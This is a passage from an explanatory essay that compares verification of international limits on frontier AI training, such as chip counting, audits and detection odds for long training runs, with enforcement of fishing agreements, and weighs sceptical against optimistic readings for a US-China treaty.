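The parties would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving. The companies that know most about this have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and if faster improvement meant a lower limit, they would have a reason to understate the rate. An agreement could restrict research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers reviewing training runs for new methods and scanning what people ask AI models to do. Both are much more intrusive than counting chips.

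Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training, the main stage of training, but acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover inference or later stages of training. A limit on pre-training alone would resemble a catch limit that counts landings but not discards.

### Advantages and disadvantages of AI verification

Chips are easier to count at the source than boats. The world has millions of fishing vessels, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But a concentrated supply helps verifiers only if the maker knows who its customers are, and CSIS also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

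Data centres also stay in one place, so an inspector who finds something suspicious can return, while a patrol may never see the same longliner again. And a data centre can record its work in far more detail than any fishing logbook.

The disadvantages are more serious. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites and run there without further training. If a Pacific country sells too many fishing days, its neighbours can deduct the excess from next year's allocation, but a later deduction would not remove a model that already exists. Secrecy is also a bigger problem. A skipper whose vessel track leaks may lose a good fishing ground, but a leak of a model's weights could give a rival the whole model.

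A single violation of an AI agreement might also do far more harm than one illegal fishing trip. The collapse in toothfish poaching counts as a success even though some poaching probably continues, because a stock can survive a small illegal catch. An AI agreement that prevented 19 out of 20 prohibited training runs might still fail if the twentieth produced the model that governments feared. Random audits would offer less protection here because they work best against repeated cheating.

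A long training run gives verifiers several chances to detect it. If each weekly check has a 10% chance of detecting the run, 13 checks over 90 days have a 75% chance of detecting it at least once. But a detection in the last week may come too late to stop anyone from copying the model.

### The sceptic's and the optimist's reading

Fisheries offer plenty of support for scepticism about AI agreements. The western Pacific's tuna commission requires observer reports on transfers at sea, but its scientists hold very few of them. Russia kept the *Palmer* off a list of IUU vessels by objecting. A government that will do that for a fishing boat will probably go further to protect an AI programme it considers vital to its security.

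An optimist would answer that the checks that worked were far from perfect. Toothfish poaching collapsed despite gaps in the patrols and catch documents, and British Columbia's logbooks closely matched the dockside counts although reviewers watched only a sample of the video. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a check on chips can be useful even if some smugglers evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

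The optimist's examples are sound, but in both an authority could punish the offender without asking another government. France and Australia could seize ships in their own waters, and Canada could make its own skippers pay for a full review of their video. The United States has similar power over companies that want to keep buying American chips, so the optimistic reading is fairly convincing for chip smuggling. It is much less convincing for a treaty between the United States and China, because each government would hold most of the evidence about its own companies, as a flag state does about its vessels, and neither could easily punish the other.
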